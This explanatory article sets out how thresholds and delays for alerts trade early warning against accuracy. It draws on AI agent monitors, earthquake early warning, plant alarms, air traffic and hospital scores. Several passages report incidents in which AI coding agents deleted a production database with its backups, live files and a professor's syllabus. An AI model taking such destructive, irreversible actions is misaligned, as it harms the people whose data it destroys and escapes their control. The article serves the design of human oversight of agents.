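# Early or accurate: timing and thresholds for alerts that ask a person to review an automated action

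## How an alert for human review works, and why most alerts can be false

An alert for human review is a signal from an automated monitor that a person should look at something and decide what to do. Nurses get these alerts from bedside machines, drivers from collision-warning systems, and security staff from software that watches a network for intruders. More recently, companies have put monitors on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by itself, running commands and changing files. In all these settings, an early alert is more often false because it rests on little evidence, but waiting for more evidence leaves less time to act, and the alert may come too late to prevent harm.

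Suppose an agent is told to free up space on a company's shared file server. It lists the folders, picks out the ones that look old and prepares a command to delete them, including one that holds a colleague's live project. A separate program, the monitor, reads each command and scores how likely it is to do harm. When the score passes a set level, the threshold, the monitor marks the command as a flagged action and sends an alert to a reviewer, who can approve, stop or change the command. The alert's only purpose is to get that decision from the reviewer. The process industries' alarm standard, ISA-18.2, similarly reserves the word "alarm" for conditions "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021).

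### From the first sign to the harm

Suppose the events on the server run like this (the times are invented):

- 12:00:00, first sign: the agent lists the contents of a folder outside its assignment.
- 12:00:30, alert: the score passes the threshold.
- 12:01:30, notice: the reviewer sees the message.
- 12:03:00, end of review: the reviewer has read the command, found out whose folder it is and decided to stop the deletion.
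- 12:03:10, intervention: the server cuts off the agent's access.
- 12:04:00, harm: without the intervention, the last recoverable copy would now be gone.

The detection delay, from first sign to alert, is 30 seconds. The lead time, from the alert to the moment when the harm occurs or nobody can undo it any more, is three and a half minutes. Out of that the reviewer's side needs 60 seconds for notice, 90 for review and 10 for intervention, 160 in all, which leaves 50 to spare. An alert prevents the harm only if

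lead time > time for notice + time for review + time for intervention.

The agent's speed sets the four minutes between first sign and harm, so every second of detection delay shortens the lead time by a second. If the monitor had watched for one more minute to be surer, the lead time would have shrunk to 150 seconds. The alert would have been correct, but the reviewer would have acted ten seconds too late to save the folder. Some systems also set a review window, which limits how long the reviewer may take before the command runs or stays blocked by default.

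In chemical plants, engineers plan for these intervals to last minutes. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from a process-safety consultancy, gives an operator a 90% chance of responding successfully only if the operator is trained, has clear indications, constantly watches the process and has more than 20 minutes to respond.

An automated action can finish before anyone has time to review it. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. It did so with a single call to the cloud provider, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder, Jeremy Crane, complained that the provider's interface required no confirmation, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's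 database* reports. Nobody can notice an alert, read it and decide what to do in nine seconds, so even an accurate alert at the moment of the call would have been too late. A useful alert had to come earlier, for instance when the agent picked up credentials that gave it access beyond its test environment.

Harm can also build up gradually. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which draws on a developer's Reddit post, describes a clean-up job that removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live. Stopping that job halfway would still have saved some files. These are the owners' accounts, and they don't show how common such accidents are, but the speeds are ordinary for a script that deletes files.

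The lead time runs until nobody can undo the harm, so backups lengthen it. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, came back from lunch to find that an agent had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He was still able to recover them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Sometimes the monitor raises an alert quickly but the human response is slow. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstructed a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 03:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password. The first alert went out at 03:44, so a faster monitor would have saved two minutes at most. An analyst recognised the attack and cut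 the server off at 07:11, and by then the attacker had used it to guess passwords over more than 5,000 connections.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

For every action it scores, a monitor either issues an alert or does not, and the action either is harmful or is not. That makes four outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct silence. Say the agents on the server take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and, wrongly, 2% of the harmless ones. An average day then looks like this:

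| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 9.5 hits | 0.5 misses | 10 |
| Harmless action | 199.8 false alarms | 9,790.2 correct silences | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

Each row of the table gives one rate. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that trigger an alert, here 95%, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that do, here 2%. A developer can measure both on a test set without knowing how rare harm is on the real server. The reviewer sees the actions in the first column, which triggered alerts. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, 9.5 out of 209.3, or about 4.5%, and the false-alarm ratio is the share that are false, about 95.5%. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 0.1%.

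Accuracy is a poor way to judge this monitor. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) defines "proportion correct" as hits plus correct silences, divided by all events. By that measure this monitor scores 98%, but one that never issued an alert would score 99.9%.

The phrase "false alarm rate" can mean either the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-events that trigger an alert, or the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alerts that are false. The same monitor could have a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-alarm ratio of 95%. In *False alarms and close calls* (2007), Barnes and colleagues gave US tornado warnings a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for 2003, meaning that about three in four warnings were false. Their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), replaced "rate" with "ratio" and reported that 10 of 26 articles using the terms in the American Meteorological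 Society's journals did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The Japanese agency mentions a third usage, in which false alarms are divided by the total number of events. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a reported figure.

### Why rare harm makes most alerts false

The monitor in the example is good by most standards, and still 21 of every 22 alerts are false. The reason is the number of harmless actions. Two per cent of 9,990 is a much bigger number than 95% of 10. In general form, which is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts:

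precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the example's numbers, the chance that a flagged action is harmful is 0.00095 ÷ 0.02093, or 4.5%. The alert raises that chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22, but a flagged action is still probably harmless because harmful actions are so rare to begin with.

Detecting more harmful actions would barely improve precision, which would reach only 4.8% even if the monitor caught every one. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%, or roughly one harmless action in 1,050.

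*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem in computer security. The base-rate fallacy means judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a system that detects every intrusion has a precision of 66%, and one with a more realistic detection rate of 70% has a precision of 58%. Even with perfect detection, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers precision to about 2%.

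The installation was hypothetical, but the conclusion does not hang on its details: as long as harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones, the false-positive rate decides nearly everything. Axelsson also expected staff to ignore a system that was wrong half the time, a claim about alarm fatigue for which he could cite studies of plant operators but no experiment in intrusion detection. (Even this careful paper slips on the vocabulary. It defines the false alarm rate as a share of harmless events and then speaks of "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms", which is a share of alerts.)

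Measurements from a working security operations centre, the unit that receives an organisation's security alerts, were even more lopsided. At the Illinois centre, Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 and could tie 1,114 of them, about one in 13,000, to successful attacks. Strictly, this is a precision, because it is a share of alerts rather than of all network events, but it is the base rate for an analyst or a second program screening those alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) treat it as a base rate in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* and conclude that Axelsson's constraint still holds.

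The order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure. The figure comes from one research centre with an unusually open network, and the researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts, some of which may have come from attacks that nobody found. Alerts also come in bursts, and the break-in of November 2021 alone set off 1,101, which would be nearly all of the 1,114. Despite the many alerts, four of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 did not show up in the network alerts.

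Some alerts called "false" correctly report what happened. In the Illinois data, 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, alerts that match their rule correctly but have an innocent explanation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that the 21 practitioners interviewed attributed most of their "false positives" to such triggers. The file server would produce many of them, for example when an agent deletes 4,000 files at the owner's request and the monitor correctly reports a mass deletion. Better detection of mass deletions would not remove that alert, because the monitor would need information about what the owner wanted.

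### Two ways to have fewer false alarms

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. The monitor still scores each command at the same moment and on the same evidence, but issues an alert only for higher scores. Because the scores of harmful and harmless commands overlap, this removes some true alerts along with the false ones. Suppose the false-positive rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the detection rate from 95% to 70%. The reviewer then gets 27 alerts a day instead of 209, and 7 of them are true, which raises precision to 26%. Three harmful actions a day pass without an alert, up from one every two days.

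The other way is for the monitor to hold back its alert until it has seen more, for instance whether the agent opens the files first or checks who owns them. New evidence can separate harmful from harmless commands better than any threshold on the old evidence could, so the false-positive rate may fall to 0.2% while the detection rate stays at 95%. Then 9.5 of about 29 alerts are true, a precision of 32%. But waiting leaves the reviewer less time to act. If four in ten of the true alerts now arrive too late, the reviewer can stop 5.7 harmful actions a day, fewer than the 7 possible with the higher threshold. All these numbers are invented, and other numbers could reverse the order. Precision doesn't account for the harmful actions that a higher threshold misses or those that waiting flags too late.

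The distinction is less clear when a monitor keeps adding evidence to a running score, because a higher threshold then also takes longer to reach. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the base-rate problem and observes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

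People who design such systems disagree about which loss to accept. Some would warn early and accept more false alarms because a miss does more harm. For this reason, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, allows for deliberate over-forecasting of rare events such as fog at airports. Others would wait until a warning is probably right, so that the reviewer has good reason to take each one seriously. Others would grade the alerts, using a quiet notice or a second check when the evidence is weak and interrupting the reviewer when it is strong. Still others would put an automatic hold on the action first and have a person review it afterwards.

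## The case for warning early and accepting false alarms

People who favor early warnings point out that a miss and a false alarm seldom do equal harm. If a needless check takes a minute and a missed deletion destroys a month of work, a monitor can be worth having even if nine in ten of its alerts are wrong. A monitor that is nearly always right probably stays silent too often. In Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, Sarah Minson, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, says that anyone issuing a warning has to weigh the cost of acting against the cost of the damage. She and her colleagues have worked out that comparison in detail for earthquakes, where nobody has time to wait for certainty.

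### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that an action is harmful. Let B be the loss that a timely response avoids, after subtracting what the response itself costs, and let C be the cost of a false alert. An alert gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it is worth sending if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C).

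With C = 1 and B = 99, the threshold is 1%. For alerts at exactly that probability, 99 false alerts lose as much in total as the one true alert saves, so the monitor breaks even. Most alerts will be somewhat more likely than that to be true, so overall precision will be above 1%, though it can still be very low.

The file server's monitor caught 9.5 harmful actions a day with about 200 false alarms at the lower threshold, and 7 with about 20 at the higher one. If the reviewer stops every harmful action that triggers an alert, then with B = 99 and C = 1 the lower threshold is worth about 741 a day and the higher one 673, even though precision is 4.5% at the lower threshold and 26% at the higher. Waiting for more evidence left time to stop only 5.7 harmful actions a day, which lowers the value to about 544.

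Which threshold is better depends heavily on how B, the benefit of catching one harmful action, compares with C, the burden of one false alarm. The lower threshold catches 2.5 more harmful actions a day but raises 180 more false alarms, so it is better only if B is more than about 72 times C. If B is only 20 times C, the burden of false alarms at the lower threshold slightly exceeds the benefit of its catches, while the higher threshold still has a net benefit of about 120C a day.

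### Why an earthquake warning cannot wait

In earthquake early warning, seismometers detect a quake that has already begun, a computer estimates its location and size, and the system sends a message to places the shaking has not reached. The message travels faster than the seismic waves. There is also more time to warn people because the first waves to arrive, the P-waves, are usually weak, and the more damaging S-waves are slower.

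The strength of the shaking depends on how large the quake becomes, which nobody knows when the alert has to go out. A quake starts on a small part of a fault and becomes large if it keeps spreading. According to USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2019), a large quake looks just like a small one in its first few seconds. During the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, the Japanese warning system's magnitude estimate rose as the fault broke, with a short delay.

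Crowell and colleagues found that the size of the P-wave in the first three to five seconds rose with the final magnitude, even for very large quakes. *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* reports a repeat of the analysis with a larger set of records from a single region, in which P-wave size did not distinguish between quakes above magnitude 7.5 that early. The evidence improves only about as fast as the quake grows. A rupture that is still speeding up after three seconds will probably last at least six, which puts it at magnitude 6.5 or more.

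Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, asked how much warning the physics allows. They assumed a system with no delays and constant, accurate data on the rupture's location and current size, but no way to tell in advance how large it would get. They used a standard equation to find the smallest magnitude that would produce a chosen level of shaking at a given distance, and a model of rupture growth to find the earliest moment at which the system could project that the quake would reach that magnitude. The warning time was the time from that moment until the shaking arrived. The results are optimistic because they chose a fast-growing rupture and let the system estimate its size at twice that speed.

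Shaking is measured here as a percentage of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking of 2%*g* is light, and moderate damage begins at about 20%*g*. The system needs roughly 18 seconds to establish that shaking of 10%*g* will reach someone 65 km away. The S-waves cover that distance in about the same time, so even a perfect system would give that person almost no warning.

San Francisco does better in the scenario that people usually cite in favour of early warning, a magnitude 8 quake that starts off the coast of northern California and breaks the San Andreas fault southwards. Twenty seconds in, the quake has reached magnitude 7, but the system's forecast for the city is still only 2%*g*. The forecast cannot reach 20%*g* until about 67 seconds in. A resident who sets an alert threshold of 20%*g* therefore gets 8 seconds of warning before shaking reaches that level. The equivalent warning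 is 19 seconds for a threshold of 10%*g*, 33 seconds for 5%*g* and 48 seconds for 2%*g*.

Systems and people take time to respond, which uses up some of this warning. Minson and colleagues, for example, allow 2 seconds for the system and 3 for the person, which would leave 3 of the 8 seconds and 43 of the 48. The drawback of the longer warning is that most quakes that trigger it stop growing before they can harm San Francisco.

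### How often a good earthquake system is wrong

In a companion study, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) set timing aside and looked only at accuracy. They imagined a system that knows a quake's final size and extent the instant it begins. Even this system makes mistakes, because the shaking at any one spot typically differs from the expected value by a factor of about two. The researchers simulated 10 million quakes spread at random across California, drew an actual level of shaking for each, and counted hits, misses and false alerts. A simulated 480,000-year history of quakes for four Californian cities gave similar results.

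The study compares users by a ratio, *r*, which is the cost of the preventable damage divided by the cost of the protective action. A user with *r* = 100 has C = 1 and B = 99, because the action costs 1 even when the alert is true. The break-even probability is therefore 1 ÷ *r*. The table is for a user who suffers damage above 20%*g*. The loss reductions of 28% and 80% come directly from the study. The other reductions and the detection rate of 84% are approximate values calculated from its formula.

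| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Detection rate | False-alarm ratio | Losses avoided, *r* = 100 | Losses avoided, *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | −49% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | −116% |

The user with *r* = 100 does best with the setting in the bottom row, where almost four in five alerts are false. With the same setting, the user with *r* = 2 takes so many needless precautions that the total cost is more than twice what the quakes alone would have caused. That user should wait for an even chance of damage, and even then gains little.

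Even with perfect information about the quake, a system that waits for an even chance of damaging shaking misses 72% of it. The cause is again the rarity of large events. Quakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so far more fall just below any alert level than above it. Only a small share of these lesser quakes shake a place much harder than expected, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the damaging shaking. The large number of harmless actions on the file server made most alerts false, and the large number of modest quakes also makes a system that waits for an even chance miss most of the harm.

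Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, tested the strategy against maps of the shaking from 143 past earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. They used the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades shaking by its effects on people and buildings. An alert sent only to the area where intensity 5 is predicted will miss some of the people who experience it, even if the earthquake's location and magnitude are accurate. Lowering the alert threshold reaches more of them and also alerts people who experience weaker shaking. The researchers call these extra alerts "precautionary alerts". The best settings sent most of them to places where people would probably feel some shaking, and also gave the longest warning times.

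Lowering the alert threshold does not always give people more warning. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake of February 2023 in Türkiye through a warning system. Alerts with thresholds of intensity 3 and intensity 4 arrived at almost the same time. Near the epicentre, even a threshold of intensity 5 delayed alerts very little.

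### ShakeAlert in 2025 and 2026

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that USGS runs for California, Oregon and Washington, has low thresholds for public alerts. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, the MyShake phone app warns of quakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher wherever shaking is predicted to reach intensity III, which many people would not notice. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones without an app, start at magnitude 5.0 and intensity IV.

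On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in northern California, and well over a million people received alerts. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports that most people in the San Francisco Bay Area felt nothing. In the same report, Robert de Groot of USGS explained that a low alert level gives people nearer the epicentre more time to react, though those closest to it will probably feel the quake before the alert arrives. The first magnitude estimate was also too high, so the alert reached as far as Reno, more than 180 miles away. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

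The false alert of 4 December 2025 is harder to defend. ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 quake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five stations, of which three had faulty communications, one had a broken seismometer and one had picked up local noise. De Groot told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert caused by something in the field. Earlier errors had sent alerts for real quakes to too many people. Six days after the alert, five members of Congress asked what safeguards the system had against anomalous readings and whether USGS was considering more verification (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry*, 2025).

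The cost formula justifies false alerts caused by real uncertainty about a quake, but not those caused by broken equipment, although preventing the latter can involve the same trade-off. ShakeAlert (2025) estimated that shaking would reach Carson City about 7 seconds after the message and Reno after about 12. If the quake had been real, an extra ten-second check would have used up all of Carson City's warning time and most of Reno's. No person could have approved the alert in that time. According to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, round-the-clock staff checked the data after the alert had gone out, then removed the quake from the agency's web pages. USGS says it will improve the safeguards while keeping detection extremely fast.

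In March 2026 the agency's automated detection system listed several more quakes, of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, that had not happened. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that no loud phone alarms followed. The listed magnitudes were all below the app's minimum.

A false tsunami alarm in Washington State was much harder to justify. After a magnitude 7.4 quake off Alaska, officials sounded sirens along the coast before they "understood the complete picture", as the state's emergency agency admits in FOX 13 Seattle's *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake*. In the agency's own modelling of a much stronger Alaskan quake, the waves take three and a half to four hours to reach the outer coast, so a few minutes of checking would have used little of the lead time. A low threshold makes sense when better evidence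 would come too late, but here that evidence would probably have come in time.

### Is a human review a cheap response?

The argument holds only when taking the protective action is a much smaller loss than the harm it could prevent. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds. Slowing a train also causes little disruption, and Metrolink, the commuter railway of Southern California, has automated it, so ShakeAlert data can slow or stop its trains without a dispatcher's decision. A magnitude 5.2 quake in April 2025 halted three of them, according to Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill*. By contrast, Minson and colleagues put the cost of an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor at more than $250 million and doubt that early warning is a good tool for such plants.

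A careful review on the file server takes only 90 seconds. Counting only the reviewer's time, a threshold of 1% is right if a mistaken deletion would take about two and a half hours of work to repair, and many folders would take far longer than that to rebuild.

A million Californians can take cover at once, but one person has to review all of the monitor's alerts. Reading 209 alerts a day takes more than five hours. If they all arrive within an eight-hour shift, the reviewer is busy about two-thirds of the time, and a true alert will often wait behind a false one. In the deletion example, the reviewer had only 50 seconds to spare, so a short queue is enough to lose the folder. The cost of a false alert then includes some of the harm that the monitor was supposed to prevent, and C rises with the number of alerts.

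A review also prevents harm only if the reviewer makes the right decision, whereas someone under a desk is safer whether or not they believed the alert. The more often reviewers skim harmful commands and approve them, the smaller B is and the higher the threshold should be. The formula still holds for human review, but a designer who enters 90 seconds of wages for C and the full value of the folder for B will set the threshold too low.

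### Does a false alert affect the next one?

The formula also treats each alert as independent of the last. In the 2019 simulation, users respond to every alert in the same way, however many earlier ones were false. If people learn to distrust the source, the loss from a false alert is C plus part of the benefit of later true alerts, and the threshold should be higher. In the Science News article, Minson and her colleagues acknowledge the danger of complacency. *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019), a commentary in the journal *Science*, is more cautious about low thresholds because evidence about how people respond is often anecdotal.

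People who favor early warning reply that frequent alerts give people practice. Minson and colleagues suggested in 2018 that alerts for weak shaking could be part of effective training, and de Groot said much the same after the alerts of June 2026. Another way to protect trust is to tell the public in advance how often alerts will come and how accurate they will be, as Minson, Cochran and colleagues propose in *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning* (2022).

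The reply is plausible for earthquakes, partly because the alerts are so infrequent. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* uses the 2019 results to estimate that a typical place in California feels about two quakes a decade, and that a system very likely to warn of both would also give about four false warnings. Someone who takes cover each time has practiced what to do in a damaging quake. But the reviewer on the file server gets 200 false alerts a day, and the correct response to each is to approve the action, so the reviewer gets hardly any practice at stopping a harmful one.

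## The case for waiting until a warning is probably right

People who favor waiting argue that reviewers' attention is scarce, so an alert should interrupt them only when it is probably right. If the monitor cannot yet tell whether an action is harmful, it should collect more evidence before alerting anyone. They accept that some alerts will come late and others will never be sent, because they want reviewers to take each alert seriously.

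### Limits on alarms in industrial plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long struggled with too many alarms. In older control rooms each alarm was a light on a panel, and adding one required wiring and panel space. After computers replaced the panels, engineers could add an alarm by typing in a number. They did so for almost everything, and operators had to deal with all of these alarms. At one Esso site, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

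Two documents set out most of the industry's response. ISA-18.2 is the American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. EEMUA 191 is a British guide, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, *Alarm Systems*, 2024). It contains no mandatory requirements, so nobody can claim to comply with it (Institution of Chemical Engineers, IChemE, 2021).

The basic rule is that every alarm needs a defined response. Engineers record the reason for each alarm, a process they call rationalisation. If nobody can name an action for the operator to take, the condition should not set off an alarm, though it may belong in a log or on a display. On the file server, an alert at the first sign of trouble, when the agent lists a folder outside its assignment, would probably fail this test because the reviewer could do little except keep watching, which the monitor already does.

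IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes on average and rates more than two in that time as poor. The interval gives the operator time to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before turning to the next alarm. During an upset, an operator should get no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. A higher rate counts as an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

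These limits are rules of thumb. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering, which gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage, explains that the targets come largely from the practical experience of companies on the drafting committees. The limits also suit large plants with a central control room, and the reviewer on the file server needs 90 seconds for a review, not ten minutes. As a rough comparison, 209 alerts a day, spread over an eight-hour shift, come to more than four every ten minutes, which is over twice the rate that counts as poor in a refinery. The higher threshold, with 27 alerts a day, produces one about every 18 minutes.

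Plant engineers start with the number of alarms one person can handle and remove alarms until the system stays within it. For earthquake warning, Minson and colleagues instead weigh the cost and benefit of a single alert and accept however many alerts result.

### Deadbands and delay timers

Many needless alarms come from a measurement that hovers around its limit. If a tank's alarm sounds at 80°C and the temperature wobbles between 79.8 and 80.2, the alarm switches on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A deadband stops this by setting a lower level for switching off, say 78°C. The alarm still sounds when the temperature first reaches 80°C, so a deadband removes the repeats without delaying the first alarm.

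A delay timer sounds the alarm only after the temperature has stayed above 80 for a set time, say 30 seconds. Brief spikes no longer disturb the operator, but every true alarm comes 30 seconds later.

*Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that delays its alerts about slugs, which are irregular surges of liquid in a pipeline. A model classifies the flow every five minutes, and the system alerts the operator only after a set number of positive results in a row, typically two to four. With a setting of four, the alert comes 15 minutes after the first positive result. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) applies the same rule to business processes and treats the threshold and the length of the delay as settings to choose together. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports one case in intensive care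 where a 14-second delay cut false alarms by half. How much a delay improves accuracy depends on how long false signals last compared with true ones.

However, plant engineers can't wait too long, because another principle on HSE's page is that an alarm must come early enough for the operator to carry out the response before the situation escalates. A 30-second delay is minor if the tank takes an hour to overheat, but serious if the operator already has less than the 20 minutes that exida considers necessary for a reliable response.

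### When an air traffic signal should sound

Air traffic controllers have another reason to want fewer alerts, since they often see the problem before the software detects it. In *Signal Design Handbook*, a guide funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) describe controllers who scan their traffic constantly and resolve many conflicts before any signal sounds. A signal that arrives afterwards gives them no new information but still interrupts them, and they need a moment to resume their earlier task.

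Air traffic controllers often receive warnings that need no action. Friedman-Berg and Allendoerfer (2008), whose figures the handbook cites, estimated how often this happened with two American warnings. For aircraft cruising between airports, 62% of the alerts that two aircraft might come too close needed no action, as did 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low. Nearer to airports, the figures were 44% and 61%.

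In many of these warnings, the software has applied its rules correctly. Two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways may briefly point at each other, and software that projects their paths in a straight line predicts a collision. The controller knows that both will keep turning. These warnings are similar to the benign triggers in security work.

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin therefore want designers to ask controllers how soon after a hazard begins they need to hear about it. Controllers need to know immediately if two aircraft are closing head-on. For a lower-priority hazard, the handbook recommends delaying the alert to give people a chance to fix the problem on their own.

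A tool called the Conflict Probe, which looks for conflicts between aircraft well in advance, has such a delay, and the length depends on the evidence. If the two aircraft are certain to come too close, the controller gets the alert 20 minutes ahead. The less likely the conflict, the later the alert, on a straight-line scale that ends at ten minutes. With p for the probability of a conflict, the rule amounts to

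minutes of warning = 10 + 10 × p.

A conflict with an even chance of happening produces an alert 15 minutes ahead. Weaker predictions don't produce an alert at that point, and many will disappear before anyone has to look at them, because one of the aircraft may turn or climb. But if a prediction is still there at ten minutes, the controller gets an alert however weak the evidence is.

An American air traffic facility can also switch off conflict alerts in an area where they are usually pointless. Staff then formally review 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have set one off, and they restore the alerts for that area if they find one that would have been right. Few of the other systems described so far measure their misses this directly. Without such a check, a monitor that rarely alerts can look better than it is.

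### How hospitals count the work behind an alert

Hospitals use early warning scores to find patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse. A nurse or doctor examines each patient with a high score, so a false alert leads to an unnecessary examination. The number needed to evaluate is the number of patients staff must examine to find one who is really deteriorating. It equals one divided by precision, so a score with a precision of 20% has a number needed to evaluate of 5. For the file server's monitor, the number is 22 at the lower threshold and about 4 at the higher.

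Researchers usually compare early warning scores by another measure, the C-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who will deteriorate has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, object that this leaves out the base rate. The C-statistic always compares one patient from each group, but on a real ward only about 2 patients in 100 deteriorate on a given day. It also combines all possible thresholds, including ones that no hospital would use because they would cause too many false alerts.

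One example compares two imaginary scores for a ward population of 100 patients. The "red" score has a higher C-statistic than the "blue" score (0.93 against 0.88). At a workable threshold, red detects 85% of deteriorations, but staff have to answer 16 alerts a day, of which only one in nine is true. Blue detects 70% with six alerts a day, of which about one in three is true. With two deteriorations a day, red finds 0.3 more patients than blue but requires ten more examinations. Each additional patient therefore takes more than 30 examinations to find, compared with red's overall average of nine.

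Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer the blue score, but they do not insist that an alert be probably right. They write that a precision below 50% may be acceptable when the event can be fatal and a brief look at the patient is enough to check the alert. They also warn against too few alerts, because staff can forget how to respond. They ask anyone who reports a detection rate to also report the workload that comes with it.

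### A more precise alert for deteriorating patients

NEWS2 is the standard score in England's National Health Service for spotting patients who are getting worse. Staff give 0 to 3 points for each of six vital signs, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and a total of 7 or more triggers an emergency response. A patient whose breathing is always fast can keep setting off alerts without getting worse.

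Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) built an alternative at a hospital in Wigan, described in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. A survival model estimates the risk that an event will happen at a given moment to someone who has not yet had it. This one is "time-varying" because it recalculates the risk whenever new observations come in. It uses current vital signs, their highs, lows or trends over the previous 12 hours, blood tests, age, frailty and the NEWS2 score itself. The history helps it distinguish a patient who is getting worse from one who is unwell but stable.

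The researchers trained the model on 32,787 patients and tested it on 2,625 who were admitted between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the test patients, 86 went to intensive or high-dependency care or died in hospital. The model has a lower, amber threshold and a higher, red one. The precision and detection rate in the table come from the study, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The alert volumes are rough because the researchers scored predictions within time windows rather than whole patients.

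| Alert | Precision | Detection rate | Number needed to evaluate | Alerts per 100 deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, 7 or more | 16% | 38% | 6.3 | about 240 |
| NEWS2, 9 or more | 23% | 18% | 4.3 | about 80 |
| Model, amber | 45% | 20% | 2.2 | about 45 |
| Model, red | 60% | 14% | 1.7 | about 25 |

The red alert is right more than half the time and produces about a tenth as many alerts as the usual NEWS2 threshold. But it detects only 14% of deteriorations, compared with 38% for NEWS2. The study's abstract calls these rates "comparable", which is hard to reconcile with a gap that large.

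Much of the gain in precision comes from a higher threshold. A fairer test of the model compares settings that detect about the same share of patients. The model's amber alert and NEWS2 at 9 or more both detect roughly one in five, and the amber alert is about twice as precise. That improvement comes from better evidence. The rest of the increase from 16% to 60% comes from accepting more missed patients, and the hospital could have achieved part of it by raising the threshold on NEWS2 alone.

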